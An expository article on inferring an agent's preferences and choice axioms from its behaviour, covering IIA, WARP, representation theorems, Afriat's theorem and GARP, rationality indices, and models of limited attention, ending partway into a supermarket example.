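# Inferring an agent's axioms of choice from its behaviour, and why preferences are hard to identify

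## What it would mean to infer an axiom from behaviour

In decision theory, an axiom of choice is a rule about how an agent's choices or preferences fit together. (The axiom of choice in set theory is unrelated.) Transitivity, the best-known example, requires an agent that ranks a above b and b above c to also rank a above c. Decision theorists use such rules to describe how people choose and to set out how a rational agent should choose. To infer an axiom from behaviour, an observer starts with a record of what an agent picked, and from which alternatives, and tries to work back to the rules, preferences and decision process behind it.

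Saying that an agent "follows" an axiom can mean three things. The agent *conforms to* the axiom when its choices satisfy it, whatever process produced them. It *operates by* the axiom when the process that produces its choices represents or applies it. It *endorses* the axiom when it accepts it as a rule its choices ought to satisfy. A machine that always dispenses the leftmost product still in stock conforms to the usual consistency axioms, though nothing inside it represents them. A flat-hunter who finds that a is better than b and b is better than c, and concludes without comparing a and c directly that a is better than c, is operating by transitivity. A philosopher can endorse transitivity and still violate it when choosing wine.

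Choices bear directly on conformity only. Getting from there to the other two relations takes extra assumptions.

### Choice functions, IIA and the weak axiom

Let X be a finite set of options, and call any nonempty subset of X a menu. A *choice function* c assigns to every menu A one member of A, written c(A), which is the option the agent would pick from A. With ten options there are 1,023 menus, and c must specify a choice from each, including menus the agent has never faced.

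The most important condition here is the *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA), under which removing an unchosen option does not change the choice. In symbols, if A ⊆ B and c(B) belongs to A, then c(A) = c(B). Economists more often cite the *weak axiom of revealed preference* (WARP), under which an agent that picks x when y is available never picks y from another menu that contains x.

WARP and IIA are equivalent for an agent that picks exactly one option from each menu. Suppose an agent breaks WARP by picking x from a menu that contains y, and y from a menu that contains x. If it satisfied IIA, it would make the same choices after both menus were cut down to {x, y}. But it can't pick both x and y from the same pair, so it must break IIA too. Conversely, an agent that breaks IIA picks x from a large menu and a different option y from a subset of that menu that still contains x.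 Since y was also on the large menu, the agent breaks WARP.

A choice function is *rationalisable* if there is a single ranking of the options, without ties, such that the agent always picks the highest-ranked option on the menu. *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023) gives a short proof that a choice function on all menus of a finite set X is rationalisable exactly when it satisfies IIA. A rationalisable choice function satisfies IIA because the best option on a menu is still the best when other options are removed. For the converse, let a₁ be the agent's choice from X, a₂ its choice from the options left after removing a₁, and so on until every option is ranked. For any menu A, let aₘ be its highest-ranked member. The agent picked aₘ from the menu {aₘ, …, aₙ}, which contains everything in A, so by IIA it also picks aₘ from A.

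The condition rules out most choice functions. With three options there are 24 choice functions, of which six are rationalisable, one for each ranking. With four options there are 20,736, of which only 24 are rationalisable. An agent that picked at random from every menu that can be formed from four options would look perfectly consistent about once in 864 tries.

The theorem's ban on ties and its assumption that the observer sees choices from all menus both matter a lot. If ties are allowed and the agent only has to pick *a* best option, total indifference rationalises any behaviour. Dean (2015), in *Choice, Preferences and Utility*, shows why the menus matter. Suppose the observer sees only pairs, and the agent picks a from {a, b}, b from {b, c} and c from {a, c}. These choices satisfy IIA trivially because no menu contains another, yet no ranking fits them because they form a cycle. Seeing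 every pair and every triple would be enough to restore the theorem. With less complete data, the observer has to look for cycles directly, and GARP, the standard condition for shopping data, is a version of that check.

The observer also has to decide which options count as the same. Osborne and Rubinstein retell a story from Luce and Raiffa about a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant who is offered salmon or steak and orders salmon. When the waiter returns to say that fried snails and frog's legs are also available, the diner, who detests both, switches to steak. The switch violates IIA, but it is sensible because a kitchen that offers frog's legs can probably cook a steak. The violation disappears if the observer treats steak from a good kitchen and steak from a doubtful kitchen as different dishes. That is reasonable here, but if the observer relabels every option by the menu it came from,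 no two menus share an option and every choice function satisfies IIA. Any test of IIA therefore also tests an assumption about which options are the same.

Completeness, the axiom that the agent can compare any two options, has a different problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) points out that if "preferring" just means being disposed to choose, completeness holds automatically, because the agent has to pick something. Someone with no view about a and b will still pick one when forced to, so forced choices can't test whether the agent has a complete mental ranking.

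A choice function also allows only one choice per menu, but real agents often choose differently from the same menu on different days. In *logit choice*, the most common model of this variation, the agent picks option x from menu A with probability exp(u(x)/s) divided by the sum of exp(u(y)/s) over every option y in A, where u is a utility function and s is a positive noise scale. The agent almost always picks the option with the highest utility when s is close to zero, and the options become closer to equally likely as s grows.

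### What a representation theorem proves

The result about IIA is one of many *representation theorems*, which are proofs that choices or preferences satisfying certain axioms can be described as maximising a certain formula. In one of the simplest, any complete and transitive ranking of finitely many options can be written as a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to better options. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern added axioms about lotteries and showed that an agent whose preferences satisfy all the axioms can be described as maximising expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the prizes' utilities.

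Economists usually qualify such descriptions with "as if". Osborne and Rubinstein grant that people rarely maximise anything consciously, but defend the assumption because behaviour can often be described as if they did. An "as if" description is enough to summarise the choices that the axioms cover, but it doesn't imply that the agent computes the formula or that the numbers in it correspond to anything the agent wants.

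Meacham and Weisberg (2011) argue in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* that an agent can be represented as having beliefs and desires it doesn't have. The cash machine at a local bank can be represented as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, but it isn't one, and they write that "Representation is one thing, reality is another". Their more careful example is Sherlock Holmes, who starts out as a genuine maximiser of expected utility. A blow to the head then gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but doesn't change his preferences between actions, so he behaves as before. He now wants Irene Adler in danger and knows how to put her there, but he keeps her safe. His preferences still satisfy every axiom, so anyone who applies the theorem to them will go on attributing to Holmes the beliefs and desires he had before the injury.

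One might object that such a mind is impossible, because part of wanting something is being disposed to go after it. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this may or may not be true, but it is an extra assumption about how desires connect to preferences, and the theorem doesn't contain it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* offers a milder defence. It grants that the derived beliefs and utilities need not be the agent's own, but argues that the best explanation of why the preferences fit the formula is that the agent does have those beliefs and utilities. This seems right for Holmes, since hardly anyone has met a person in his condition. But the argument is strong only if the rival explanations are weak, and some of them are quite ordinary. It also relies on knowing which kinds of mind are common, which the choices alone don't show.

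### Three agents with the same choices

Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, distinguish an agent's *mental preference* from its *behavioural preference*, which economists tend to conflate. The mental preference is how the agent actually evaluates the options. The behavioural preference is a ranking that would reproduce the agent's choices if maximised. The standard approach assumes that the agent sees the options as the observer does, that its choices fit some ranking, and that this ranking is the mental one. Choice functions let an observer test only whether the choices fit a ranking.

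The other two assumptions can fail without any sign in the observed behaviour. Rubinstein and Salant imagine someone who receives the files of two job candidates in alphabetical order and picks candidate A. An observer concludes that this person thinks A is the better candidate, but the person never reads the files and just likes taking the top one from the pile.

Suppose three agents choose from menus drawn from the options a, b and c. The *maximiser* likes a more than b and b more than c, and takes the option it likes most. The *minimiser* likes c more than b and b more than a, but always takes the option it likes least. The *satisficer* checks the available options in the fixed order a, b, c and takes the first that is good enough, which a and b are and c isn't. If nothing on the menu is good enough, it takes the last option it checks.

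| Menu | Maximiser | Minimiser | Satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b, c} | a, the most liked | a, the least liked | a, the first good enough |
| {a, b} | a, the most liked | a, the least liked | a, the first good enough |
| {a, c} | a, the most liked | a, the least liked | a, the first good enough |
| {b, c} | b, the more liked | b, the less liked | b, the only one good enough |

The table is the entire choice function, since menus with one option leave nothing to choose. As long as the options stay the same, no further question about which option an agent would take from a menu can distinguish the three agents.

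The minimiser example comes from Rubinstein and Salant, who ask the reader to suppose that happiness can be measured perfectly and that someone acts to minimise it. The cause might be a fault in the person's "operating system", a mental disorder, or a rule of thumb unrelated to what the person likes. The example is extreme, and some philosophers would deny that a person can like something if the liking has no influence on choice. Still, it shows that consistent choices prove little about welfare, because the ranking that perfectly rationalises the minimiser's choices is the reverse of the minimiser's mental preferences.

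The satisficer's behaviour can arise without any fault or disorder. The procedure comes from Herbert Simon, and Osborne and Rubinstein illustrate it with an employer who interviews candidates in alphabetical order and hires the first acceptable one. They prove that such an agent is rationalisable if the order is fixed. In the ranking that rationalises its choices, the acceptable options come first, in the order of the scan, followed by the unacceptable ones in reverse order. For the satisficer in the table, this gives a over b over c, the same behavioural preference as for the other two agents.

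But that ranking puts a above b only because the agent habitually looks at a first. The agent may have no view about which is better, or it may even like b more and never find out because it stops at a.

All three agents conform to IIA and WARP, but only the maximiser chooses by taking the top option in a ranking. Even the maximiser need not represent IIA internally, because always taking the best option in a fixed ranking satisfies IIA whether or not the agent could recognise the rule. Nobody has asked the agents whether they endorse either axiom.

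### Identification

A feature of an agent is *identified* when the data, together with the stated assumptions, fit only one value of it. It is *partly identified* when they narrow it down to a set of values. How far the data narrow it down depends on the assumptions, as the table shows.

If we assume that the agent maximises its own liking, we can identify that liking completely from the table, because two maximisers with different strict rankings must disagree about some pair and will choose differently when they face it. If we assume only that the agent either maximises or minimises, two likings fit the table, each the reverse of the other. Narrowing the possibilities to these two is nearly useless, because they disagree about every comparison.

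Now assume that the agent satisfices. Any of the eight subsets of {a, b, c} might be the acceptable options, and the agent might scan in any of six orders, which makes 48 candidates. Eight of them reproduce the table:

- a and b are acceptable, and the agent looks at a before b (three possible orders);
- only a is acceptable, and the agent looks at c before b (three orders);
- everything is acceptable, and the agent scans a, b, c;
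- nothing is acceptable, and the agent scans c, b, a.

This is a more useful kind of partial identification. Under all eight candidates, b is acceptable only if a is, and c is acceptable only if both a and b are. The candidates differ on whether b is acceptable, and we can't tell from the table whether it is.

An observer can sometimes check whether the agent satisfices, instead of assuming it, by recording more than menus and choices. In *A model of choice from lists*, Rubinstein and Salant (2006) let the observer see the order in which the options appear. If the observer shows the pair as a, b and then as b, a, the maximiser and the minimiser choose a both times, but a satisficer that scans in the order of display chooses a and then b.

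They also prove a general result. Suppose that splitting a list into parts, choosing from each part and then choosing among the winners always gives the same pick as choosing from the whole list. Then exactly one ranking, with ties allowed, fits the choices, with the agent always taking either the first or the last option listed within each tied group. For the satisficer, that ranking has a and b tied above c, which recovers much of the real procedure.

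Shuffling the display changes nothing when the list exists only in the agent's head, as when a researcher thinks of possible topics one after another. An observer who sees the menus but not the orders will see the satisficer choose sometimes a and sometimes b from the same pair, which looks just like indifference in an ordinary maximiser. Even when the observer sees the order, the tie between a and b shows only that the agent treats them alike when it chooses, because a satisficer that privately likes b more will produce the same data.

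The order of display doesn't help tell the minimiser from the maximiser either. In separate work, Salant modelled decision processes as automata, machines that move between a fixed number of internal states, and measured the complexity of a choice rule by the smallest number of states an automaton needs to carry it out. He found that any rule less complex than utility maximisation produces framing effects, that is, choices that shift with the presentation. So an agent whose choices never shift must be following a rule at least as complex as utility maximisation. This inference from behaviour to process is loose, and it applies equally to the minimiser and the maximiser. Telling them apart takes another kind of evidence, such as the happiness measure in Rubinstein and Salant's story.

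Some preferences can't be inferred from choices even when the agent truly maximises its preferences. Rubinstein and Salant describe a game in which two players each pick a or b. Both players like it best when both pick a, next best when both pick b, and least when they fail to match. An observer can infer from a player's moves that the player prefers to match whatever the other does, but not that the player prefers both-a to both-b, because neither player can choose between those outcomes alone. A player who preferred both-b to both-a would respond to the other's moves in the same way. Calling both-b a bad result for the players relies on this comparison, which can't be inferred from their moves.

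### Which ambiguities matter

Some failures of identification are harmless. An observer can write the maximiser's ranking with the utilities 3, 2 and 1 or with 100, 50 and 0. When the outcomes are certain, only the order of the numbers has meaning, so both sets describe the same preferences.

However, an ambiguity that is harmless for one question can be serious for another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two even-chance gambles, one between prizes with utilities 2 and 4, the other between prizes with utilities 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so an expected-utility maximiser takes the first gamble. If the 5 is changed to a 10, the four prizes stay in the same order, but the averages become 3 and 5, so the maximiser takes the second gamble instead. When the choices include gambles, the observer is therefore free to change only the zero point and the unit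 of the utility scale, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

The same question comes up for whole theories of the agent. Zynda, in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, observed that preferences which fit expected utility theory also fit a description on which the agent's degrees of belief break the laws of probability, unless one assumes the expected utility framework. Whether this describes a different mind is open to argument. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* compares it to measuring length, where we normally add the parts to get the whole but could use a scale on which we multiply them. The lengths themselves would be the same, and on that view Zynda's alternative is the old theory in new notation. But the same paper also constructs rivals that no change of notation can turn into the original theory, because they give the agent really different beliefs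 and then adjust what it values in each situation to keep every preference the same.

The ambiguity among the three agents is of this serious kind. If someone tries to help them by replacing a with c, the minimiser is better off, the maximiser is worse off, and the satisficer gets something it considers not good enough.

The three agents also choose differently when a new option is added. Suppose each agent likes a new option d more than anything it has come across so far, and the satisficer considers d last. From {a, b, c, d}, the maximiser chooses d. The minimiser still chooses a, and so does the satisficer, because it stops before reaching d. An observer who had taken all three agents in the table for maximisers, and then learned how much each liked d, would predict d for all three and be wrong about the minimiser and the satisficer.

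## Consumer budgets: testing for one stable ranking

The theorem about IIA requires the agent's choice from every menu, and nobody has data like that. An economist studying a shopper may have a few dozen purchases. Each is a choice from an infinite menu, all the bundles of goods the shopper could have afforded at the time. These data are useful because prices and spending determine exactly which bundles were on the menu.

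In 1938 Paul Samuelson used this fact to make utility maximisation testable against a record of purchases. His weak axiom is WARP with the affordable bundles as the menu. Kübler, Malhotra and Polemarchakis (2020) note in *Identification of preferences, demand and equilibrium with finite data* that the axiom is necessary but not sufficient for utility maximisation. It compares purchases two at a time, so it can miss a longer cycle. Hendrik Houthakker's strong axiom of 1950 ruled out cycles of every length. In 1967 Sydney Afriat found a necessary and sufficient condition for a finite list of purchases, which is what researchers have. Hal Varian later put Afriat's condition into its current form, GARP. Unlike Houthakker's axiom, GARP allows indifference curves (sets of bundles that the shopper likes equally) to have flat stretches, as Crawford and De Rock (2013) explain in *Empirical Revealed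 Preference*.

### GARP and Afriat's theorem

At purchase t, the shopper faces prices pₜ and buys the bundle qₜ. A bundle q would have cost pₜ·q at those prices. The shopper directly reveals a preference for qₜ over another purchased bundle qₛ if qₛ would have cost no more than the shopper spent, that is, if pₜ·qₜ ≥ pₜ·qₛ. The preference is strict if qₛ would have cost less. Direct comparisons can also form a chain from qₜ through other purchased bundles to qₛ. GARP requires that no chain with a strict step leads back to its starting bundle.

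Total indifference would be consistent with any purchases, so the theory usually rules it out by assuming that the shopper prefers having more. If qₛ would have cost less than the shopper spent, the shopper could have bought qₛ plus a little more of everything, and must therefore strictly prefer the purchased bundle to qₛ.

Afriat's theorem states that, for any finite list of purchases, the following are equivalent:

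- some utility function without a point of complete satisfaction rationalises the purchases;
- the purchases satisfy GARP;
- there are numbers Uₜ and λₜ > 0, one pair for each purchase, such that Uₜ − Uₛ ≤ λₛ(pₛ·qₜ − pₛ·qₛ) for every s and t;
- a continuous, increasing and concave utility function rationalises the purchases.

We can read Uₜ as the utility of the bundle bought at t, and λₜ as the utility of a little extra money at that time. An observer can look for suitable numbers by linear programming, and the numbers then yield a utility function for every possible bundle x:

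u(x) = the minimum, over all purchases s, of Uₛ + λₛ(pₛ·x − pₛ·qₛ).

This function fits because it gives no affordable bundle a higher value than the one the shopper bought. Any x that was affordable at purchase s cost no more than qₛ, so the expression for s is at most Uₛ, and so is u(x). The inequalities guarantee that u(qₛ) equals Uₛ.

For example, suppose a shopper has 10 to spend. At prices (1,2) the shopper buys (4,3), meaning 4 units of the first good and 3 of the second, and at prices (2,1) the shopper buys (3,4). In each case the other bundle would have cost 11, so the purchases don't show which bundle the shopper prefers, and GARP holds. Setting both U's to 10 and both λ's to 1 satisfies the inequalities and gives u(x) = min(x₁ + 2x₂, 2x₁ + x₂).

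Concavity implies that a mixture of two equally good bundles is at least as good as either. Although this seems to restrict the consumer's tastes, no finite set of purchases from ordinary budgets can count against it, because the theorem shows that if some utility function fits the purchases, a concave one does too.

### Measuring a violation

Suppose another shopper, also with 10 to spend, buys (2,4) at prices (1,2) and (4,2) at prices (2,1). Each time, the other bundle would have cost 4 + 4 = 8, so each bundle is revealed to be strictly better than the other. Afriat's inequalities require U₁ − U₂ ≤ −2λ₂ and U₂ − U₁ ≤ −2λ₁. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λ's are positive.

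Almost every real data set contains some violation, so researchers want to know how bad it is. Afriat's *critical cost efficiency index* (CCEI) measures how far the budgets must shrink before the contradiction goes away. For a number e between 0 and 1, the observer counts qₜ as revealed preferred to qₛ only if e(pₜ·qₜ) ≥ pₜ·qₛ, and the CCEI is the largest e for which GARP then holds. For this shopper, any e above 0.8 leaves a budget larger than 8, the cost of each rejected bundle, so the contradiction remains. At e = 0.8 each rejected bundle costs exactly as much as the reduced budget, so neither comparison is strict. The choices then satisfy GARP, because the shopper could be indifferent between the two bundles, and the CCEI is 0.8.

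Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025), in *Ever Since Allais*, describe the shortfall from 1 as money left on the table. For example, the utility function from the consistent example assigns a utility of 8 to both (2,4) and (4,2). At prices (1,2), the shopper spent 10 on (2,4) but could have got the same utility by spending 8 on (4,2), so a fifth of the money was wasted. The data don't show that the shopper has this utility function, but a score of 0.8 implies that, under any continuous and increasing utility function, at least one of the purchases wasted at least a fifth of the money spent on it.

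The score depends only on the worst violation, so one large violation can lower it more than many small ones. The Houtman–Maks index avoids this by counting the purchases in the largest set that are consistent with each other, here one out of two. The money pump index measures how much money a trader could extract from the shopper. The trader could buy (2,4) for 8 at the second prices and sell it to the shopper for 10 at the first, then buy (4,2) for 8 at the first prices and sell it for 10 at the second, making 4 on sales of 20.

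An observer can't tell from these numbers why the violation occurred. The shopper may have miscalculated, failed to notice some options, or wanted different things on the two days. GARP tests for one stable ranking, because an observer who allowed a new ranking for every purchase could rationalise any set of purchases.

It's also tempting to treat a GARP violation as a failure of transitivity, since GARP is about cycles. With two goods the data can't support that. As Dembo and colleagues explain, a result from 1958 by Rose shows that, with only two goods, every violation of GARP contains a violation of WARP. Three goods are enough to separate the two conditions. Suppose a shopper with 4 to spend makes these purchases:

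| Prices | Buys, for 4 | Could have bought for 3 | Couldn't afford, at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,2,3) | (1,0,1) | (1,1,0) | (0,1,1) |
| (3,1,2) | (1,1,0) | (0,1,1) | (1,0,1) |
| (2,3,1) | (0,1,1) | (1,0,1) | (1,1,0) |

No two of these purchases contradict each other, yet together they form a strict cycle.

Dembo and colleagues looked for people like this by giving each subject 50 budgets to divide among three assets. About 84 percent of the subjects violated GARP, and everyone who did also violated WARP. The budget reductions needed to restore the two conditions were identical for all but four people. So theories that keep complete preferences and give up only transitivity can't account for these choices, because they allow cycles but not contradictions between two purchases.

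### How hard the test is to pass

A pass means little if almost any behaviour would pass. Suppose a shopper picks a random point on each of the two budget lines in the examples above. The purchases contradict each other only if the first contains fewer than 3⅓ units of the first good and the second contains fewer than 3⅓ units of the second good. Each of these has a probability of one third, so the random shopper passes eight times out of nine. If income changes but relative prices don't, the budget lines never cross, and a shopper who spends the whole budget can't fail.

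In 1987, Stephen Bronars proposed measuring a test's power by simulating such random shoppers on the budgets that the real subjects faced. The test's power is the share of simulated shoppers that violate GARP.

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) used this benchmark in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, now a standard reference for the field. They studied 1,182 adults from a representative online panel of Dutch-speaking households. In each of 25 rounds, a subject divided points between two accounts by clicking on a budget line. The computer then picked one of the two accounts with equal probability, and only the points in that account counted. At the end, it paid out one randomly chosen round. The two "goods" were money in two equally likely situations, and the slope of the line set their relative price.

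The average CCEI was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12 percent on average to remove a subject's violations. Choi and colleagues found no violations in 22.8 percent of the subjects, and 45.2 percent scored above 0.95, a threshold Varian had suggested. All 25,000 simulated random shoppers violated GARP, with an average score of 0.659, so random clicking can't explain the results, though most people fell somewhat short of perfect consistency.

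The study is known mainly for linking the score to wealth. In the main sample of 517 households, Choi and colleagues found that a score one standard deviation higher for whoever handled the finances was associated with 15 to 19 percent more household wealth, depending on the specification. These estimates adjusted for current income, education, occupation and household structure, and adding income from earlier years barely changed the result. They took this as evidence that the score captures a general ability to make good decisions.

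That is right only if the score is a fairly lasting feature of the person, and later studies give reasons to doubt this. Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022), in *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, estimated how much of the variation in scores comes from stable differences between people. A reliability of 1 would mean that all of the variation does. By a common convention, reliability is poor below 0.5 and good from 0.75. When they split each Dutch subject's choices into two halves and scored them separately, reliability was 0.503. In four other published data sets it ranged from 0.183 to 0.483. In their own preregistered experiment, which tested 148 people twice with three versions of a sharing task, it ranged from 0.434 to 0.515. *Influence of memory processes on choice-consistency* reports essentially no correlation (−0.033) between two rounds of CCEI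 scores.

Nitsch and colleagues attribute the low reliability to small differences between people rather than large measurement error. If nearly everyone scores high, small fluctuations can change their ranking. Low reliability doesn't explain away the wealth result, because noise in a score usually hides a correlation and seldom creates one, but it does make a single person's score a poor guide to that person's consistency.

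A person's score in one setting is also a poor guide to their score in another. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,055 regular customers of a Chinese supermarket chain for a budget experiment much like the Dutch one, and scored the same people on two years of meat and vegetable purchases. The average scores were nearly identical, 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket, but the two scores were uncorrelated. Another 302 customers did three experimental tasks, about risk, sharing and food, and their scores on these tasks had correlations between 0.25 and 0.41.

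The supermarket score may just be a weak measure. To compute it, Chen and colleagues had to average prices within each month and assume that tastes for meat and vegetables don't depend on what else the customer buys. They also tried a tougher benchmark than Bronars's, made by shuffling each person's own spending shares among that person's budgets. In the experiment, 77 percent of the customers did clearly better than this benchmark, compared with only 23 percent in the supermarket. For most customers, then, the high supermarket score owed little to how they responded to prices.

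### What a pass identifies

Even if an agent passes the test perfectly, we still don't know how it chooses, as with the maximiser, the minimiser and the satisficer. An agent that always spends half its money on each of two goods will never violate GARP, because its purchases maximise the product x₁x₂, but it never needs to compare two bundles. Researchers have also given budget tests to language models, and passing doesn't show how those models choose either. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that people may use a simple rule to cope with a complicated task, and Chen and colleagues cite experiments by de Clippel and others in which people with consistent choices often did so.

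Some consistent choices don't look sensible. In the Dutch study, 29 people almost always put all their points into the same account. Someone who does this in every round gets a perfect score, because the choices maximise a utility function that counts only that account. But the accounts were equally likely to pay, and the favourite was often the more expensive one. To detect this, Choi and colleagues added a copy of every choice with the accounts swapped and scored the combined data. The average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733. This test is stricter because it also assumes that a sensible person treats two equally likely accounts as interchangeable.

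Even if the agent maximises a ranking, a finite set of purchases fits many rankings. For example, the consistent shopper bought (4,3) and (3,4). The utility function min(x₁ + 2x₂, 2x₁ + x₂) makes the two bundles equally good. Adding 0.5 to 2x₁ + x₂ makes (3,4) better, and adding it to x₁ + 2x₂ instead makes (4,3) better. All three functions fit both purchases.

Even so, the two purchases allow a sharp prediction. Suppose both prices change to 1 and the shopper has 7 to spend. Both old bundles are now just affordable, so whatever the shopper buys is revealed to be at least as good as each of them. To avoid a contradiction, the new bundle must cost at least 10 at each of the old price pairs. Only bundles with between 3 and 4 units of each good meet this condition on the new budget line, and they make up one seventh of it. Crawford and De Rock describe the general method, which finds inner and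 outer bounds for the indifference curve through any bundle. The bounds can be far apart when there are few purchases, and they tighten as more are observed.

Without further assumptions, an agent's ranking may remain unidentified no matter how many choices the observer sees. *Preference Identification* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2017) gives a simple example. An agent chooses between pairs of numbers from 0 to 1 and always prefers the larger, but the observer offers only numbers strictly between 0 and 1. After any finite number of choices, some continuous ranking fits all of them and yet puts 0 above 1. Such a ranking falls steeply between 0 and the smallest number offered so far, then rises from there. More data can narrow the interval in which the fall occurs but cannot rule it out.

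For bundles of goods, the assumption that more is better rules out such rankings. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2019), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, prove that the observer's estimates then converge on the agent's ranking as choices accumulate. Kübler and colleagues ask instead which comparisons a finite data set can settle for good. The results need different assumptions:

| Data | What the observer can recover | Assumptions |
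|---|---|---|
| Ever more choices from pairs, no mistakes (Chambers and colleagues) | Every ranking in the assumed class that fits the data approaches the agent's | Preferences are complete and continuous, more of every good is strictly better, and a weak form of transitivity holds; the pairs eventually probe the whole space |
| Ever more choices from pairs, with mistakes (Chambers and colleagues) | The ranking that contradicts the fewest choices approaches the agent's, with probability tending to 1 | The same preferences; bundles drawn independently at random from the whole space; ties have probability zero; the agent picks the better option more than half the time |
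| Finitely many choices from pairs (Kübler and colleagues) | For a given x that is strictly better than y, proof that it is | Preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and more is better; the pairs come to cover the space as data grow |
| Finitely many purchases from budgets (Kübler and colleagues) | The same | The same preferences, which must also be strictly convex and "Lipschitzian"; prices come to cover all possibilities |

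The weak form of transitivity is that if x is at least as good as y, y is strictly better than z, and z is at least as good as w, then x is at least as good as w. Since full transitivity isn't assumed, the observer can check whether the estimates converge on a fully transitive ranking. The same approach works for other restrictions, such as a particular way of discounting the future. If the estimates converge on a preference that violates the restriction, the restriction doesn't hold for this agent.

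A finite number of choices from pairs of bundles can reveal a strict preference. Suppose the agent strictly prefers (5,5) to (3,6). By continuity, small changes to the bundles don't reverse this preference, so the agent will also choose, say, (4.9,4.9) over (3.1,6.1), or some pair closer to the originals. Once the observer sees such a choice, every ranking that satisfies the assumptions must put (5,5) above (3,6), because (5,5) has more of everything than the chosen bundle and (3,6) has less of everything than the rejected one. Near-ties may take a long time to settle, and no finite data set settles all of them, but Kübler and colleagues show that the unsettled region can become as small as the observer likes.

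Purchases are harder to learn from because the observer can't offer just any pair of bundles and has to link them through a chain of budgets. Strict convexity means that a mixture of two equally good bundles is strictly better than either. The Lipschitz condition means that, within a bounded region, the distance from one indifference curve to a slightly better one can vary along the curve by at most a fixed factor. Kübler and colleagues point out that the result fails without the Lipschitz condition and that no finite set of purchases can test either assumption, so anyone who infers an exact preference from purchases relies on an assumption that those purchases can't refute.

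The version with mistakes requires the agent to choose correctly more often than not on every pair, although the observer needn't know how often the agent errs or on which pairs. If someone reliably picks the worse of two bundles because its packaging looks bigger, the observer will mistake that bias for a taste, and collecting more choices will only make the observer more confident in the error.

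## Choice reversals: limited attention or shortlisting

An agent that breaks WARP can't be using a single ranking to pick the best option from the whole menu, but it may still have a stable ranking. Suppose someone searching for a hotel online reads only the first page of results and books the best hotel on it. If one of the hotels they passed over fills up, another moves from the second page to the first, and they may book that one instead of their original choice. This reversal violates WARP even though the person's tastes haven't changed.

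Marketing researchers call the options that an agent actually attends to its *consideration set*. The observer usually can't see this set. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, credit the philosopher Daniel Hausman with the point that any preference fits any choices if the observer assumes nothing about which options the agent notices. Whatever the agent's ranking, it might have noticed only the option it chose, which is then trivially the best one it noticed. The same is true of choice probabilities, as Cheung, Lin and Sheu (2026) note in *Revealed Attentional Interference*, because an agent that picks x 30 percent of the time might notice nothing but x on those occasions.

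So an observer can't infer preferences from choices without assuming something about attention. The standard theory avoids the problem by assuming that the agent considers everything on the menu.

### Attention filters

Masatlioglu and his coauthors assume much less. Γ(S) denotes the agent's consideration set when the menu is S. They call Γ an *attention filter* if removing an option the agent ignores leaves the consideration set unchanged. In symbols, if x is in S but not in Γ(S), then Γ(S) = Γ(S \ {x}), where S \ {x} is the menu S without x.

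The condition holds for someone who considers only the three cheapest suppliers or the first page of search results. It also holds for someone who decides which options are worth inspecting, because removing an option they had already decided to skip gives them no reason to reconsider. The exception is a menu that carries information, like the one with frog's legs.

Suppose the agent picks x from a menu but picks something else once y is removed. If the agent had ignored y, removing it would not have changed the consideration set or the choice. The agent must therefore have noticed y and picked x anyway, so it prefers x to y.

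Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that these comparisons, and any that follow from them by transitivity, are all one can infer about preferences from the choices. They take any ranking that agrees with the comparisons and suppose that the agent always notices the option it picks and everything ranked below it. This pattern of attention is an attention filter, so the ranking fits the choices.

The model fails if the comparisons contradict each other. Suppose an agent picks a from {a, b, c} but c from {a, c}, which reveals that it prefers a to b. If it also picks b from {a, b, d} but d from {b, d}, it prefers b to a. No ranking and attention filter can produce these four choices. Masatlioglu and colleagues show that choices from all menus fit the model exactly when the comparisons contain no cycle, which they express as a weakened form of WARP.

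A second theorem shows that if the choices reveal that the agent prefers x to y, then it must have missed x whenever it picks y from a menu that contains x. This matters to a firm with an unpopular product, because the remedy depends on whether customers dislike the product or have never noticed it.

Their main example is an agent whose choices from pairs form a cycle. Two very different interiors fit its choices:

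| Menu | Choice | Notices, if it ranks z over x over y | Notices, if it ranks x over y over z |
|---|---|---|---|
| {x, y, z} | x | x and y | everything |
| {x, y} | x | both | both |
| {y, z} | y | only y | both |
| {x, z} | z | both | only z |

When y is removed from the full menu, the agent switches from x to z. It must therefore have noticed both x and y on the full menu, and it prefers x to y. Both accounts of the agent's internals agree on this. But z could be the agent's favourite, its least favourite or in between, so its choices don't help someone decide whether to draw its attention to z.

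With only three options, all 24 choice functions fit the model. Every comparison ranks the agent's choice from the full menu above another option, so no cycle can arise. Only six of the 24 functions fit a single ranking with full attention.

### Welfare without a model of choice

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to judge an agent's welfare without specifying how the agent chooses. Under their criterion, y is strictly better than x if the agent sometimes picks y when x is available and never picks x when y is available. If the choices conflict, the criterion doesn't rank the two options.

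This approach is appealing because several processes can fit the same choices, as the table shows, and a policymaker may have no good way to decide between them. Bernheim and Rangel argue that the policymaker doesn't have to, because one can judge welfare without explaining the behaviour. Under the criterion, the policymaker also defers to the agent, ranking two options only when the agent's own choices are unambiguous.

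However, Masatlioglu and colleagues construct a case in which the criterion gets the agent's preference backwards. A supermarket has two aisles with room for two products each. A shopper ranks t over x over z over y but only visits the first aisle. The shop always puts y and z there when it has them. Because x and y come in big boxes that don't fit in the same aisle, x goes in the first aisle only when y is out of stock. The shop puts t there only if space remains after it has placed everything else.

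| In stock | In the first aisle | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| x, y, z, t | y, z | z |
| x, z, t | x, z | x |
| x, t | x, t | t |
| x, y | y | y |

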